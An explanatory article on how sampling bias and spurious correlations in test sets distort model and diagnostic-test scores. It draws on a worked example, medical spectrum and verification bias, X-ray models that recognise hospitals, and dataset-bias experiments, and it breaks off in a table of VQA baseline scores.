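# Sampling bias in model evaluations: how spurious correlations in a test set distort scores, and how to detect them

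## How the choice of test cases can change a model's score

Sampling bias in a model evaluation is a systematic error in the score caused by how people gathered the test cases. It can occur even when the model is sound, the marking is correct and the evaluators are honest. An evaluation runs a model on a test set, a fixed collection of cases whose right answers the evaluators know, and usually reports the share the model got right. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that answered 430 of 500 questions correctly. It notes that people report such a score because they expect it to generalise beyond those questions, often as far as a claim that a system is safe. The target population is the set of cases to which the score should generalise, meaning those on which someone will use the model or about which someone wants to draw a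 conclusion.

The choice of test cases distorts a model's score when it ties the right answer to an incidental feature, such as how early-stage a project is. Machine learning researchers usually call such a link a spurious correlation. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an association between the right answer and an attribute that does not itself predict the answer, and attributes it largely to selection bias in datasets.

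An artefact is a feature that correlates with the right answer because of how someone made the test set, and that does not correlate with it in the same way in the target population. A confounded sample is a test set in which an artefact and the right answer occur together, so evaluators cannot tell from the score whether a model knows the answer or only reacts to the artefact. To find out, they have to split the test set into cells, each containing cases that share both the right answer and the value of the artefact. Ye and colleagues make the same split and call the cells groups. Researchers disagree on whether a correlation that also holds in the world should be called an artefact. In the example below, the correlation holds only in the test sets.

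### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two models predict whether projects will succeed. Half of the projects in the target population are early-stage and half are mature, and half of each group succeed, so a project's stage does not help predict its outcome. Model A is right 75% of the time for every combination of stage and outcome. Model B predicts failure for nearly all early-stage projects, so it is right on 90% of the early failures but only 10% of the early successes. On mature projects it is right 70% of the time, whether they succeed or fail. The four combinations are equally common in the population, so B's true accuracy is the average of 90%, 10%, 70% and 70%. That is 60%, which is 15 percentage points lower than A's.

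Suppose two evaluators each build a test set of 200 projects. In Sample 1, most failures are early-stage projects and most successes are mature ones. In Sample 2, the pattern is reversed.

| Cell | Share of population | Cases in Sample 1 | Cases in Sample 2 | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early failures | 25% | 90 | 10 | 75% | 90% |
| Early successes | 25% | 10 | 90 | 75% | 10% |
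| Mature failures | 25% | 10 | 90 | 75% | 70% |
| Mature successes | 25% | 90 | 10 | 75% | 70% |

On Sample 1, B gets 81 early failures, 1 early success, 7 mature failures and 63 mature successes right. Its score is 152 out of 200, or 76%, which puts it ahead of A. On Sample 2, B has the same accuracy in every cell but gets only 88 out of 200 right, or 44%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

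These scores are more useful alongside the score of an artefact-only rule, which answers from the artefact alone. Here, the rule predicts that early-stage projects fail and mature ones succeed. Its score shows how well a model could do on the test set without being able to judge a project.

| | Target population | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Model B | 60% | 76% | 44% |
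| Artefact-only rule | 50% | 90% | 10% |

The obvious checks on Sample 1 would reveal nothing wrong, because it matches the population in both stage and outcome, with 100 early-stage and 100 mature projects, and 100 failures and 100 successes. Breaking the scores down by stage would be even more misleading, since B scores 82% on the early-stage projects in Sample 1 although its true accuracy on such projects is 50%. Only a table of stage against outcome shows that two of the cells have just ten cases each, and that B got only one of the ten early successes right. Ye and colleagues describe a measure based on this split, called the worst-group error, which is the error rate in whichever cell a model handles worst. It is 25% for A and 90% for B, whatever the mix of cells, though on Sample 1 the figure for B would be estimated from only those ten early successes.

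### The size of the distortion, and when two models change places

A model's score on a test set is the average of its accuracies in the cells, weighted by each cell's share of the test set. Its true accuracy is the same average with the population's shares. Subtracting one from the other gives the distortion:

distortion = sum over cells of (share in sample − share in population) × accuracy in the cell

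For B on Sample 1, the distortion is 0.20 × 0.90 − 0.20 × 0.10 − 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.16, which is the 16-point difference between 60% and 76%. On Sample 2, every difference in shares changes sign, so the distortion is −16 points. A scores 75% on any mix because it is equally accurate in every cell and the differences in shares always add up to zero. A skewed sample distorts a model's score only if the model's accuracy differs between the overrepresented and underrepresented cells.

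The same sum also gives the shift in one model's lead over another. A's lead over B is −15 points on early failures, +65 on early successes and +5 in each mature cell, which averages +15 in the population. With these leads in place of the accuracies, the sum gives a shift of −16 points on Sample 1, so A goes from leading by 15 points to trailing by 1. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (2026) states the general rule that two methods swap ranks exactly when the shift is opposite in sign to the original margin and larger in size.

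B outscores A when more than 87.5% of the test cases fit the pattern "early fails, mature succeeds", assuming that early and mature cases are equally common both among the cases that fit and among those that do not. B is right on 80% of the cases that fit and 40% of the rest, so if r is the share that fit, B's score is 0.4 + 0.4r, which equals A's 75% at r = 0.875. The artefact-only rule scores r, so B overtakes A once that rule scores above 87.5%. In a test set of 200, this requires more than 175 cases that fit the pattern, and Sample 1 has 180.

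The condition implies that a change of sample should often undo narrow leads but not wide ones, and measurements on real benchmarks mostly agree. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied WN18RR, a benchmark on which models fill in missing links between word meanings. It keeps 41,105 of the 112,199 word meanings available for the task in its source, the lexical database WordNet. Li trained the models on the fuller network and scored them with and without the excluded meanings among the candidate answers. Of 15 pairs of models, one demonstrably changed order: DistMult led ConvE by 0.0057 on the benchmark's own candidates, on a scale from 0 to 1, but trailed it by 0.0104 on the full set. This reversal disappeared when Li weighted the excluded meanings to resemble the kept ones in how many links they have.

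Language models' results shift more. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared 15 models on questions pooled from many benchmarks, and 29.5% of the pairs had one order on science questions and the opposite order on art and sports. A question's subject is not an artefact, but the share of questions on each subject affects scores in the same way. When the researchers selected sets of 1,000 English questions in four different ways, a model's accuracy differed by 3.4 points on average between the least and most favourable selections. That is enough to reorder models with close scores, but few others. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rebuilt five benchmarks from the questions that least favour one family of models over another. On four of the five, pairs within 5 points of each other changed order more often than on comparable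 random subsets, by 5 to 19 percentage points. On the fifth, there was almost no difference.

*Judging by the Cover* (2026) filtered TruthfulQA, a test of whether models prefer true answers to popular falsehoods, by removing the answer pairs in which surface features give away the true answer. This left 476 of the 790 pairs. The ranking of 14 models on the remaining pairs still had a correlation of 0.915 with their ranking on the full test. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the filtered set. Two models with adjacent ranks can swap places even when the correlation across 14 models is high, so this result conflicts less with Zheng and Yang's than it may appear to.

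### Errors that look similar

Random sampling error is the scatter that comes from testing on a limited number of cases. It shrinks as the test set grows, but the distortion stays. On 200 cases from the source behind Sample 1, B's score of 76% has a standard error of about 3 points. On 20,000 cases from the same source, the standard error falls to 0.3 points, but the score still settles at 76%, not 60%. The larger test can also make B's misleading lead over A look reliable. A one-point lead is well within sampling error on 200 cases, but on 20,000 it is more than two standard errors if the models err independently of each other.

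Leaked answers are a separate problem from sampling bias. If test questions appear in a model's training data, the model may recall the answers instead of working them out. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that 38% reuse existing benchmarks or exams, which raises this risk. New questions remove the risk, but they don't correct sampling bias if they come from the same source. B would score 76% again on new projects from the source behind Sample 1, even if no model had seen them.

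Nor is anything wrong with the labels in Sample 1: a panel of experts could check all 200 outcomes and correct none. Random labelling errors also have a milder effect. If a tenth of the outcomes in a representative test set were wrong, A would score 70% instead of 75% and B 58% instead of 60%. Both scores move towards 50%, the gap narrows, and A stays ahead. (Labelling errors that cluster in one cell can do worse.)

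The distortion is most often confused with shortcut learning, which happens in training. A model whose training data contain many early-stage failures may learn to rely on the stage. Ye and colleagues explain that ordinary training minimises the average error regardless of which features the model uses, so the model tends to rely on easy ones. They cite networks that detected pneumonia from metal tokens that differed between hospitals' X-rays. A shortcut is a property of the model, whereas the distortion also depends on the test set. B's scores in the tables would be the same if its harshness came from an instruction. The two problems often occur together because developers commonly split one collection into training and test sets, which then have the same skew.

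Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026), in *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, separated the effects of biased training data and biased test data in an experiment on rain forecasts. Heavy rain is rare, so the makers of forecasting datasets deliberately include a larger share of rainy scenes than occurs naturally. The researchers trained the same model twice, once on a wet-biased set and once on a uniform random sample of equal size, and tested both versions on a wet-biased set and a uniform one. One of their measures was frequency bias, the number of map points where the model forecasts rain divided by the number where rain fell, so 1 is ideal. For light or heavier rain, the version trained on the wet-biased set had a frequency bias of 1.54 on the uniform test set, meaning it forecast rain much too often, but 0.69 on the wet-biased test set, where it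 forecast rain much too seldom.

The uniformly trained version showed the same contradiction, with a frequency bias of 1.38 on the uniform test set and 0.59 on the wet-biased one, so the choice of test set was enough to cause it. Training had a smaller effect, since uniform training removed only about 30% of the excess rain. A developer who tuned the model on the wet-biased test set could make its forecasts worse in practice. Metzl and colleagues increased a setting that ties the forecast more strongly to the satellite images. At its highest value, the frequency bias improved to 0.94 on the wet-biased set but worsened to 2.06 on the uniform set, which resembles the weather the model would face.

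### Reweighting and its cost

Evaluators who know each cell's share of the population can correct the skew by reweighting, which counts cases from over-represented cells for less and cases from under-represented cells for more. A case's weight is its cell's share of the population divided by that cell's share of the sample. In Sample 1, the weight is 0.25 / 0.45, or about 0.56, for early failures and mature successes, and 0.25 / 0.05, or 5, for early successes and mature failures. B's 81 and 63 right answers in the two large cells then count as 45 and 35, and its 1 and 7 right answers in the two small cells count as 5 and 35. The total is 120 out of 200, which matches B's true score of 60%. A's score stays at 75%.

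The method also worked on the rain forecasts. Metzl and colleagues had recorded the probability that their procedure would select each scene for the wet-biased test set, and they weighted each scene by the inverse of that probability. The weighted set gave a frequency bias of 1.540, compared with 1.541 on the uniform set.

Reweighting makes the scores less precise. In the reweighted Sample 1, twenty projects carry half of the total weight. If B had got two early successes right instead of one, its score would have been 2.5 points higher. Survey statisticians measure this loss of precision with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For Sample 1 that is 40,000 / 555.6, so the 200 cases provide about as much information as 72 cases drawn at random. A's standard error rises from 3.1 to 5.1 points.

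Reweighting fails if a cell is empty. Suppose Sample 1 had no early successes. The evaluators could still balance the other three cells, and B would come out at 76.7%, ahead of A, but they would have no evidence about the missing cell. B's accuracy over the whole population could lie anywhere between 57.5% and 82.5%, depending on how it does on that quarter. The evaluators can still calculate what result in the missing cell would change the order, and Li gives the general form of this calculation. B leads by 1.7 points on three quarters of the population, so A is the better model overall if it leads by more than 5 points on the remaining quarter. Its actual lead there is 65 points. Such gaps are common. In Li's audit of ten widely used benchmarks, seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have evaluated. The rain forecasters face the same problem with SEVIR, a popular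 collection of weather events. As Metzl and colleagues point out, reweighting requires that every case had a known chance, above zero, of being included, and the way SEVIR's makers selected events does not meet that condition.

Reweighting can also mislead when a cell has cases but they are not typical of it. Suppose the ten early successes in Sample 1 were all projects with famous backers, and B recognised six of them as promising. The reweighted score would be 72.5%, because the weight of 5 multiplies the effect of anything unusual about those ten projects. Reweighting by cell assumes that the model is as accurate on a cell's sampled cases as on the rest of the cell, and evaluators cannot confirm this from the test set alone.

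A test set can also contain artefacts that nobody thought to record. Reweighting for project stage, for example, would not correct for a second artefact, such as the length of the project descriptions. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), on tests of gender bias in models that process images and text, reports that incidental features make the measured bias unreliable and that removing all of them from a dataset is very hard. It recommends publishing, next to each bias score, how much the score changes when such features change.

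### How confounded samples arise

The simplest way to end up with a biased sample is to take the cases from two sources. For example, an evaluator might take failed projects from a register of abandoned prototypes and successful ones from a directory of established firms. The result looks like Sample 1, and the two groups probably also differ in format and writing style, since each source has its own.

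An earlier decision can have the same effect even when all the cases come from one source. Suppose an investor's archive holds only projects that passed a first screening, and the screeners passed early-stage projects only if they looked exceptional. Most early-stage projects in the archive will then have succeeded, as in Sample 2. Studies of medical tests can end up with an unrepresentative mix of patients in the same way, when doctors' earlier choices determine who enters the study.

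Test cases written on request reflect their writers' habits. Someone who has to invent fifty failing projects in an afternoon may well give most of them two founders and a sketch, because that is how they imagine a failing project.

The makers of a benchmark can also use a model to select the cases. Suppose they want hard questions, so they start with 1,000 projects that mirror the target population and keep only those on which B is wrong. This leaves 25 early failures, 225 early successes and 75 cases from each mature cell. Successes now make up 90% of the early-stage projects, compared with 50% in the population, so the selection has created an artefact. A still scores 75% on this benchmark if its errors are unrelated to B's. A third model with B's accuracy in every cell, but whose errors within the cells are unrelated to B's, would score 37.5%, compared with 60% on the original 1,000 projects.

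## Medical tests judged on the wrong patients, from 1978

Medical researchers were writing about skewed test samples by the 1970s. They evaluate a diagnostic test by comparing its results with those of a reference standard (a biopsy, for example), which is the most reliable way available to tell who has the disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

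Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of evaluations to find out why many tests had seemed promising at first but later proved worthless. They blamed two faults. Some researchers had not kept the reading of the test separate from knowledge of the diagnosis. Others had studied too narrow a range of people, with or without the disease, which can make a test look better than it is. Researchers now call this second fault spectrum bias.

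### The very ill and the very healthy

One of Ransohoff and Feinstein's examples was carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a substance that some cancers release into the blood. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett (1994), in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, describe an early study in which 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum had raised levels, a sensitivity of 97%. Healthy people and people with various other conditions had much lower levels, so the test looked promising for diagnosis and perhaps for screening. They report that accuracy fell sharply in later studies, which included patients with earlier-stage cancers and patients with other bowel diseases. Doctors stopped using CEA to detect the disease but continued using it to monitor patients already known to have it.

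Livingstone, Hampson and colleagues (1974), in *Carcinoembryonic Antigen in the Diagnosis and Management of Colorectal Carcinoma*, measured CEA in 137 patients before surgery and reported the results by stage, from A (the earliest) to D (the most advanced). The test was positive in 14% of stage A patients and 79% of stage D patients. The table compares these figures with those for a newer kind of test, which looks for fragments of DNA in the blood. The newer figures come from *Diagnostic Accuracy of Blood-Based cfDNA/ctDNA Tests for Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a meta-analysis in which 27 of 58 studies gave results by stage. The two staging systems correspond only roughly. The last row shows what each test's sensitivity would be in a hypothetical sample with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of patients at the four stages, from earliest to most advanced.

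| Stage | CEA, 1974 | Blood DNA tests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A, or I | 14% | 70% |
| B, or II | 54% | 82% |
| C, or III | 60% | 85% |
| D, or IV | 79% | 90% |
| Mostly early sample | 42% | 79% |

A researcher who recruited only stage D patients would report a sensitivity of 79% for CEA, but the same test detects 42% of the cancers in the mostly early sample. Sensitivity is an average over stages, so it follows the distortion formula in the previous section. The newer tests lose only 11 points because their results depend less on stage. The newer tests do worse on advanced adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, with a pooled sensitivity of 46%. A study that recruits only cancer patients and healthy volunteers leaves out people with these growths.

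The mix of stages probably explains only part of CEA's decline. The original 97% was well above even the 79% that Livingstone and colleagues found at stage D. The original sample of 36 patients was small, and the laboratories may have used different cut-offs for a raised level.

The choice of people without the disease matters just as much. Suppose a researcher compares hospital patients who have advanced bowel cancer with healthy students. The rule "anyone who looks ill has cancer" would classify nearly everyone correctly. It is an artefact-only rule, because looking ill is an artefact in this sample. It would fail in a clinic, where most people come because something is wrong with them. Jaeschke and colleagues write that almost any test can tell the healthy from the severely affected. A doctor needs a test that separates the disease from other conditions that resemble it.

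### When only some patients get the definitive test

A study can enrol the right patients and still produce biased results if only some of them receive the reference standard. Biopsies and angiograms (X-rays of blood vessels filled with dye) are invasive, so doctors tend to order them for patients whose first test was positive. Sometimes they have no choice. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of scans for the spread of oesophageal cancer. A surgeon can take a sample from a bright spot on the scan, but if the scan shows nothing, there is no obvious place to sample.

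Begg and Greenes warned in *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias* (1983) that leaving out the unverified patients can seriously distort the results, and showed how to adjust for this problem, now called verification bias. Cronin and Vickers illustrate the correction in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008) with a hypothetical screening programme of 500 people.

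| First test | People | Biopsied | Disease found | No disease found | Estimated with disease | Estimated without disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Negative | 400 | 40 | 5 | 35 | 50 | 350 |

Among the biopsied patients alone, 50 of the 55 with the disease had tested positive, a sensitivity of 91%. Only 35 of the 60 without it had tested negative, a specificity of 58%. These figures leave out most of the people who tested negative. The correction assumes that the disease is as common among the unbiopsied as among the biopsied, provided they had the same result on the first test. Two thirds of the biopsied positives had the disease, so about 67 of all 100 positives should have it. Of the biopsied negatives, one in eight had it, which gives 50 of the 400. In general:

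corrected sensitivity = (positives × disease rate among verified positives) / (positives × disease rate among verified positives + negatives × disease rate among verified negatives)

The corrected sensitivity is 66.7 / 116.7, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 350 / 383.3, or 91%. The test therefore misses 43% of cases and raises false alarms for 9% of people without the disease, although it had seemed to catch nearly every case and raise many false alarms. The calculation reweights the biopsied patients so that each one who tested negative counts as 10 people and each one who tested positive counts as 1.33.

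The correction assumes that, among people with the same first result, the choice of whom to biopsy was unrelated to who was ill. Doctors may well break this assumption by choosing patients with worrying symptoms. If they chose the 40 negatives who had a biopsy that way, the disease would be rarer among the other 360. At a rate of 2% there would be about 7 more cases instead of 45, and the true sensitivity would be about 85%. De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers cannot check the assumption against their data, because the information they would need is missing. Researchers can record why doctors chose each patient and use those reasons in the correction, or work out how the answer changes under other assumptions.

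Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, applied two correction methods to real data. Of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease, only 471 also had an angiogram, and 44 of those had a negative scan. The uncorrected sensitivity was 97.5% and the specificity 14.4%. Begg and Greenes's method changed them to 81.9% and 59.2%. The other method, which allows the choice of who gets an angiogram to depend on the disease itself, gave 71.2% and 64.4%. By either method's estimates, the uncorrected figures are badly wrong, but the two sensitivity estimates differ by more than ten points.

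The correction is also unreliable when there are few false negatives (ill people whose first test was negative). In the example with 500 people, the corrected sensitivity would be 77% if two of the 40 people biopsied after a negative test had the disease, 87% if one did, and 100% if none did. Cronin and Vickers then simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which a tenth received the reference standard. They scored the test by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen ill person above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true value was 0.75, and the corrected estimates averaged close to it, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. They estimated that such a study is about as precise as one with 100 people who all receive the reference standard.

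Where possible, it's better to get the missing diagnoses. Jaeschke and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 69% of patients with reassuring scans got an angiogram, compared with 92% of the others. The investigators followed 150 patients with reassuring scans but no usable angiogram for a year, without giving them anticoagulants. None developed a detectable clot. Adding them to the 480 patients whose angiograms had shown no clot raises the scan's specificity from 52% to 63%, if both high-probability and intermediate scans count as positive.

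But follow-up may not detect the same disease as the reference standard. De Groot and colleagues re-examined a study of a simple test for elbow fractures. The plan was to X-ray people who tested positive and telephone the others a week or so later, but 181 people with negative results had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to estimate the results for everyone, the chance that a person with a negative result really had no fracture fell below the 97% that the test needed to be useful.

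### How much study design inflates accuracy

In 1999, Lijmer and colleagues measured how much such faults affect published results. In 184 studies of 218 diagnostic tests, they compared studies that had each fault with studies of the same test that did not. The worst design was the case-control study that recruits diseased patients and healthy people separately. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021), a review of sources of bias, calls the resulting groups "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy", and cites Lijmer and colleagues' finding that such studies overestimate performance threefold.

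The threefold figure refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds of one in people without it. Tripling this ratio does not triple sensitivity. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has an odds ratio of 16, and raising both to about 87% triples it to 48. The confidence interval for the threefold figure was 2.0 to 4.5. Using different reference standards for positive and negative results, as in the elbow study, inflated the odds ratio by a factor of 2.2, and interpreting the reference standard with knowledge of the test result inflated it by a factor of 1.3.

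A larger analysis in 2006 covered 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had odds ratios 4.9 times as high, but only five studies had that design and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so this result alone is compatible with no inflation. The distortion was severe for a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about drinking. Less extreme design choices had clearer effects. Odds ratios were 1.5 times as high in studies that did not enrol eligible patients consecutively, and 1.6 times as high in studies that collected data retrospectively.

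Recruiting people because a doctor had referred them for the test had the opposite effect. Studies that did this had about half the odds ratio of studies that recruited by symptoms. A plausible reason is that doctors don't order the test when the diagnosis seems obvious or the disease seems unlikely. That leaves the hard cases, so the test looks worse than it would on everyone with the symptoms.

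In the 2006 results, incomplete verification made no consistent difference to the odds ratio. This is compatible with Begg and Greenes, because the odds ratio can stay the same when sensitivity and specificity change. In the example with 500 people, it is 14 both before and after the correction, because the rise in specificity exactly offsets the fall in sensitivity. Anyone who looked only at the odds ratio would miss a 34-point error in sensitivity.

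A case-control design hardly inflates the measured accuracy of some tests. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) is a meta-analysis of nine studies, four of which included controls who were not suspected of having the disease. Excluding those four did not materially change overall performance, with a pooled sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 99%. But with only five studies left, the interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so a fair amount of inflation remains possible.

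Case-control studies can also avoid the problem by drawing both groups from the same set of patients. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (2008) started from a full cohort of patients with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein. The researchers repeatedly selected patients with and without a clot from this cohort, and the average accuracy across 100 simulated samples was similar to that in the whole cohort. Doctors had suspected a clot in the controls too, so the controls had the kinds of complaint that a useful test has to distinguish from a clot.

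### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Machine learning brought a new version of the problem, because a neural network can use details of an image that a radiologist would ignore. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays and tested them across three American hospital systems, with 158,323 images in all. About a third of the images from one system, Mount Sinai, showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from another, the National Institutes of Health. When the researchers pooled the two sets, a network could predict pneumonia better than chance just by recognising which system an image came from.

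The best network had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from the pooled collection, but only 0.815 on images from the third system. A rule that ignored the X-ray's contents and ranked patients by how common pneumonia was at their hospital scored 0.861 on the pooled images. A model could therefore achieve most of the network's apparent skill just by recognising the hospital. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images. The metal tokens mentioned in the previous section are one of the signs that can identify a hospital.

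A model's accuracy may fall at a new hospital because the patients there are harder to diagnose, so the fall alone doesn't prove that the model relied on an artefact. Zech and colleagues therefore also selected images from the pooled collection so that pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one. The tenfold difference improved the networks' scores on pooled test images but not on images from the third system. This is much stronger evidence than the fall alone, because the collections were built to differ only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

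The first collections of COVID-19 X-rays had an even tighter link between source and diagnosis. Researchers needed images quickly, and many used different sources for patients with and without the disease. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021), most published papers took their images without COVID-19 from a database of children aged one to five. If the patients with COVID-19 are adults, a model can score well by telling adults from children.

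DeGrave and colleagues (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested models that detect COVID-19 in radiographs on images from other hospitals. The models did well on new images from the collection they were trained on, but lost half of their predictive performance on a second collection. Models trained on the second collection also did well on its own images and badly on the first collection, even though the researchers had expected fewer problems with the second, whose images all came from one region. Drawing cases from similar hospitals was therefore not enough to remove the artefacts.

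Removing the known artefacts was not enough either. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (2021) avoided the large age difference, used better images and cropped each picture to the lungs, but its networks still learned to tell the sources apart. The researchers could only guess how. Sicker patients may have been lying down instead of standing, for example, or a COVID-19 ward may have had its own X-ray machine. Posture partly reflects how ill a patient is, so it may help a model at one hospital and mislead it at another where staff X-ray everyone lying down.

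### Records that end just before the diagnosis

Evaluators of models that predict disease from health records must also decide when each patient's record should stop. If the records of cancer patients run up to the day of diagnosis, they include the scans and referrals that led to it. A rule that flags anyone with a recent biopsy order would then appear to detect cancer very well. It would miss the same patients a year earlier, when a warning could be more useful, because no biopsy would have been ordered yet. Yuan and colleagues named this problem temporal bias in 2021. They argued that case-control studies exaggerate the importance of events close to the diagnosis when the period the studies cover doesn't match what doctors know at the time of a prediction.

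In *TrajOnco*, Zeng, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed their evaluation to avoid the most obvious form of this bias. Their system uses language models to read a patient's records in order and estimate the risk of cancer. They distinguish predicting an imminent diagnosis, in a patient who already has clear symptoms, from detecting cancer one to three years ahead, and warn that the signals weaken as the interval grows. They therefore deleted all records from the year before each diagnosis. For each of 15 cancers, they tested the system on 500 patients and 500 people without that cancer, matched by sex and age group.

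The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for colorectal cancer to 0.80. On the lung cancer test, the system scored 0.785, close to the 0.796 of a conventional model trained on more than 300,000 patients' records. With the final year of records removed, the system needed a long history to score well. In a separate lung cancer experiment, its AUROC was 0.614 when it saw only the most recent part of the remaining record, half a year on average, and 0.789 when it saw an average of 5.7 years.

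The one-year gap removes the biopsy orders, but it doesn't make the sample representative. Everyone with cancer in the test set is a year away from a diagnosis, whereas a doctor using the system would see people at every stage before diagnosis and wouldn't know how long each had left until then. Half of the people in the test set are later diagnosed with cancer, far more than in any screening programme. That proportion doesn't directly affect the AUROC, but it does affect the share of warnings that turn out to be right.

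### A bias, or a real difference between patients

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, object to calling all of this bias. They prefer "spectrum effect", arguing that a test really does perform differently in different groups. Many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for instance, when blood glucose passes a threshold, and a slightly inaccurate measurement is most likely to misclassify people whose true level is close to it. A test will therefore make more mistakes in a population with many borderline people, even though the test is the same.

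They show how large the effect can be by simulating two populations in which 20% of people have the disease. In the first, many people are near the threshold, and the test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, the ill and the healthy form two well-separated groups, and the figures are 98% and 99%. As a real example, Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for heart disease in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17 in people with lower blood pressure, but by only 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure. On this view, a test has no single sensitivity, and researchers should report how its accuracy varies with the patients.

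The objection is valid but limited. If a hospital measures a test's accuracy on its own patients, the result is correct for that hospital and misleads only when someone applies it elsewhere. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A family doctor reads that a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%, from a study that compared patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients at an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time using the study's figures, but 50% of the time using those for the general population. The doctor might prescribe antibiotics at 78% but hesitate at 50%.

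But the argument doesn't justify every sample. No doctor sees only people with advanced cancer and healthy volunteers, so the sensitivity and specificity from a study of those two groups don't describe any real group of patients. The same is true of a collection in which all the COVID-19 patients are adults and all the others are small children. The argument also doesn't cover verification bias, where the error comes from leaving some patients out of the calculation, even if the study chose the right patients.

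The two views lead to much the same advice. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend developing and evaluating a test on the population in which doctors will use it, and describing the participants in detail, including how severe their disease was. If a study gives results for each stage, as Livingstone and colleagues did for CEA in 1974, a doctor whose patients mostly have early cancers can work out the sensitivity to expect, provided that those patients are similar enough to the study's patients at the same stage.

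## Models that answered without the question, from 2011

Before networks learned to tell one hospital's X-rays from another's, a classifier had done something similar with ordinary photographs. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to tell which of 12 collections an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. Researchers used these collections to develop and test object recognition. The classifier was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for random guessing. This was only partly because the collections favoured different subjects, such as city streets or landscapes. When Torralba and Efros used only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, the classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection mostly showed cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

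These differences change a model's score. Torralba and Efros trained a classifier on ImageNet to find pictures with people. They tested it on six collections, each time using 50 pictures with a person and 1,000 without. On a scale where 100 means that every picture with a person ranks above every picture without one, it scored 20.7 on ImageNet's own test pictures, 76.7 on Caltech-101 and 8.9 on SUN09. Torralba and Efros say all these collections try to represent the same visual world, yet a researcher could have called the classifier good or nearly useless depending on which one they picked. The source of an image can also become an artefact, as with the COVID-19 X-rays.

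Larger collections have not solved the problem. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment with three huge collections of internet images. A modern network identified the source collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. As a control, Liu and He split a single collection at random into several pretend collections. A network could then succeed only by memorising training images, which doesn't help with new ones, so the 84.7% reflects real differences between the collections.

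### How a partial-input baseline works

A similar experiment can find artefacts inside the test items. A partial-input baseline is a model that gets only part of each item, such as a question about a photograph without the photograph. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the usual procedure, which amounts to this:

1. Choose a part of the item that a model should need, and delete it from every training and test item.
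2. Train a new model from scratch on what remains of the training items.
3. Score it on what remains of the test items.
4. Compare its score with random guessing and with always giving the most common answer.

The last comparison can change what a score means. On one of the language tests discussed below, a model that saw half of each item scored 85.3%, the same as always giving the most common answer, so its score is not evidence of a clue in the visible half. On another, a similar model scored 86.6% when the most common answer would have scored 65.4%, which is evidence that the visible half contained a clue.

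A partial-input baseline can reveal an artefact that nobody suspected, unlike an artefact-only rule, because training can pick up any pattern that predicts the answer. In Sample 1 of the worked example, a model trained only on the projects' stages would have scored 90%.

### Questions about photographs that nobody showed the model

*VQA* (2015) introduced a test with about 614,000 free-form questions on 205,000 photographs. An answer earned full marks if at least three of the ten people asked had given it. The table shows models' and people's scores with and without the photographs, although people and models answered different portions of the test.

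| Who or what answered | Score |
|---|---|
| A rule that always answers "yes" | 29.7% |
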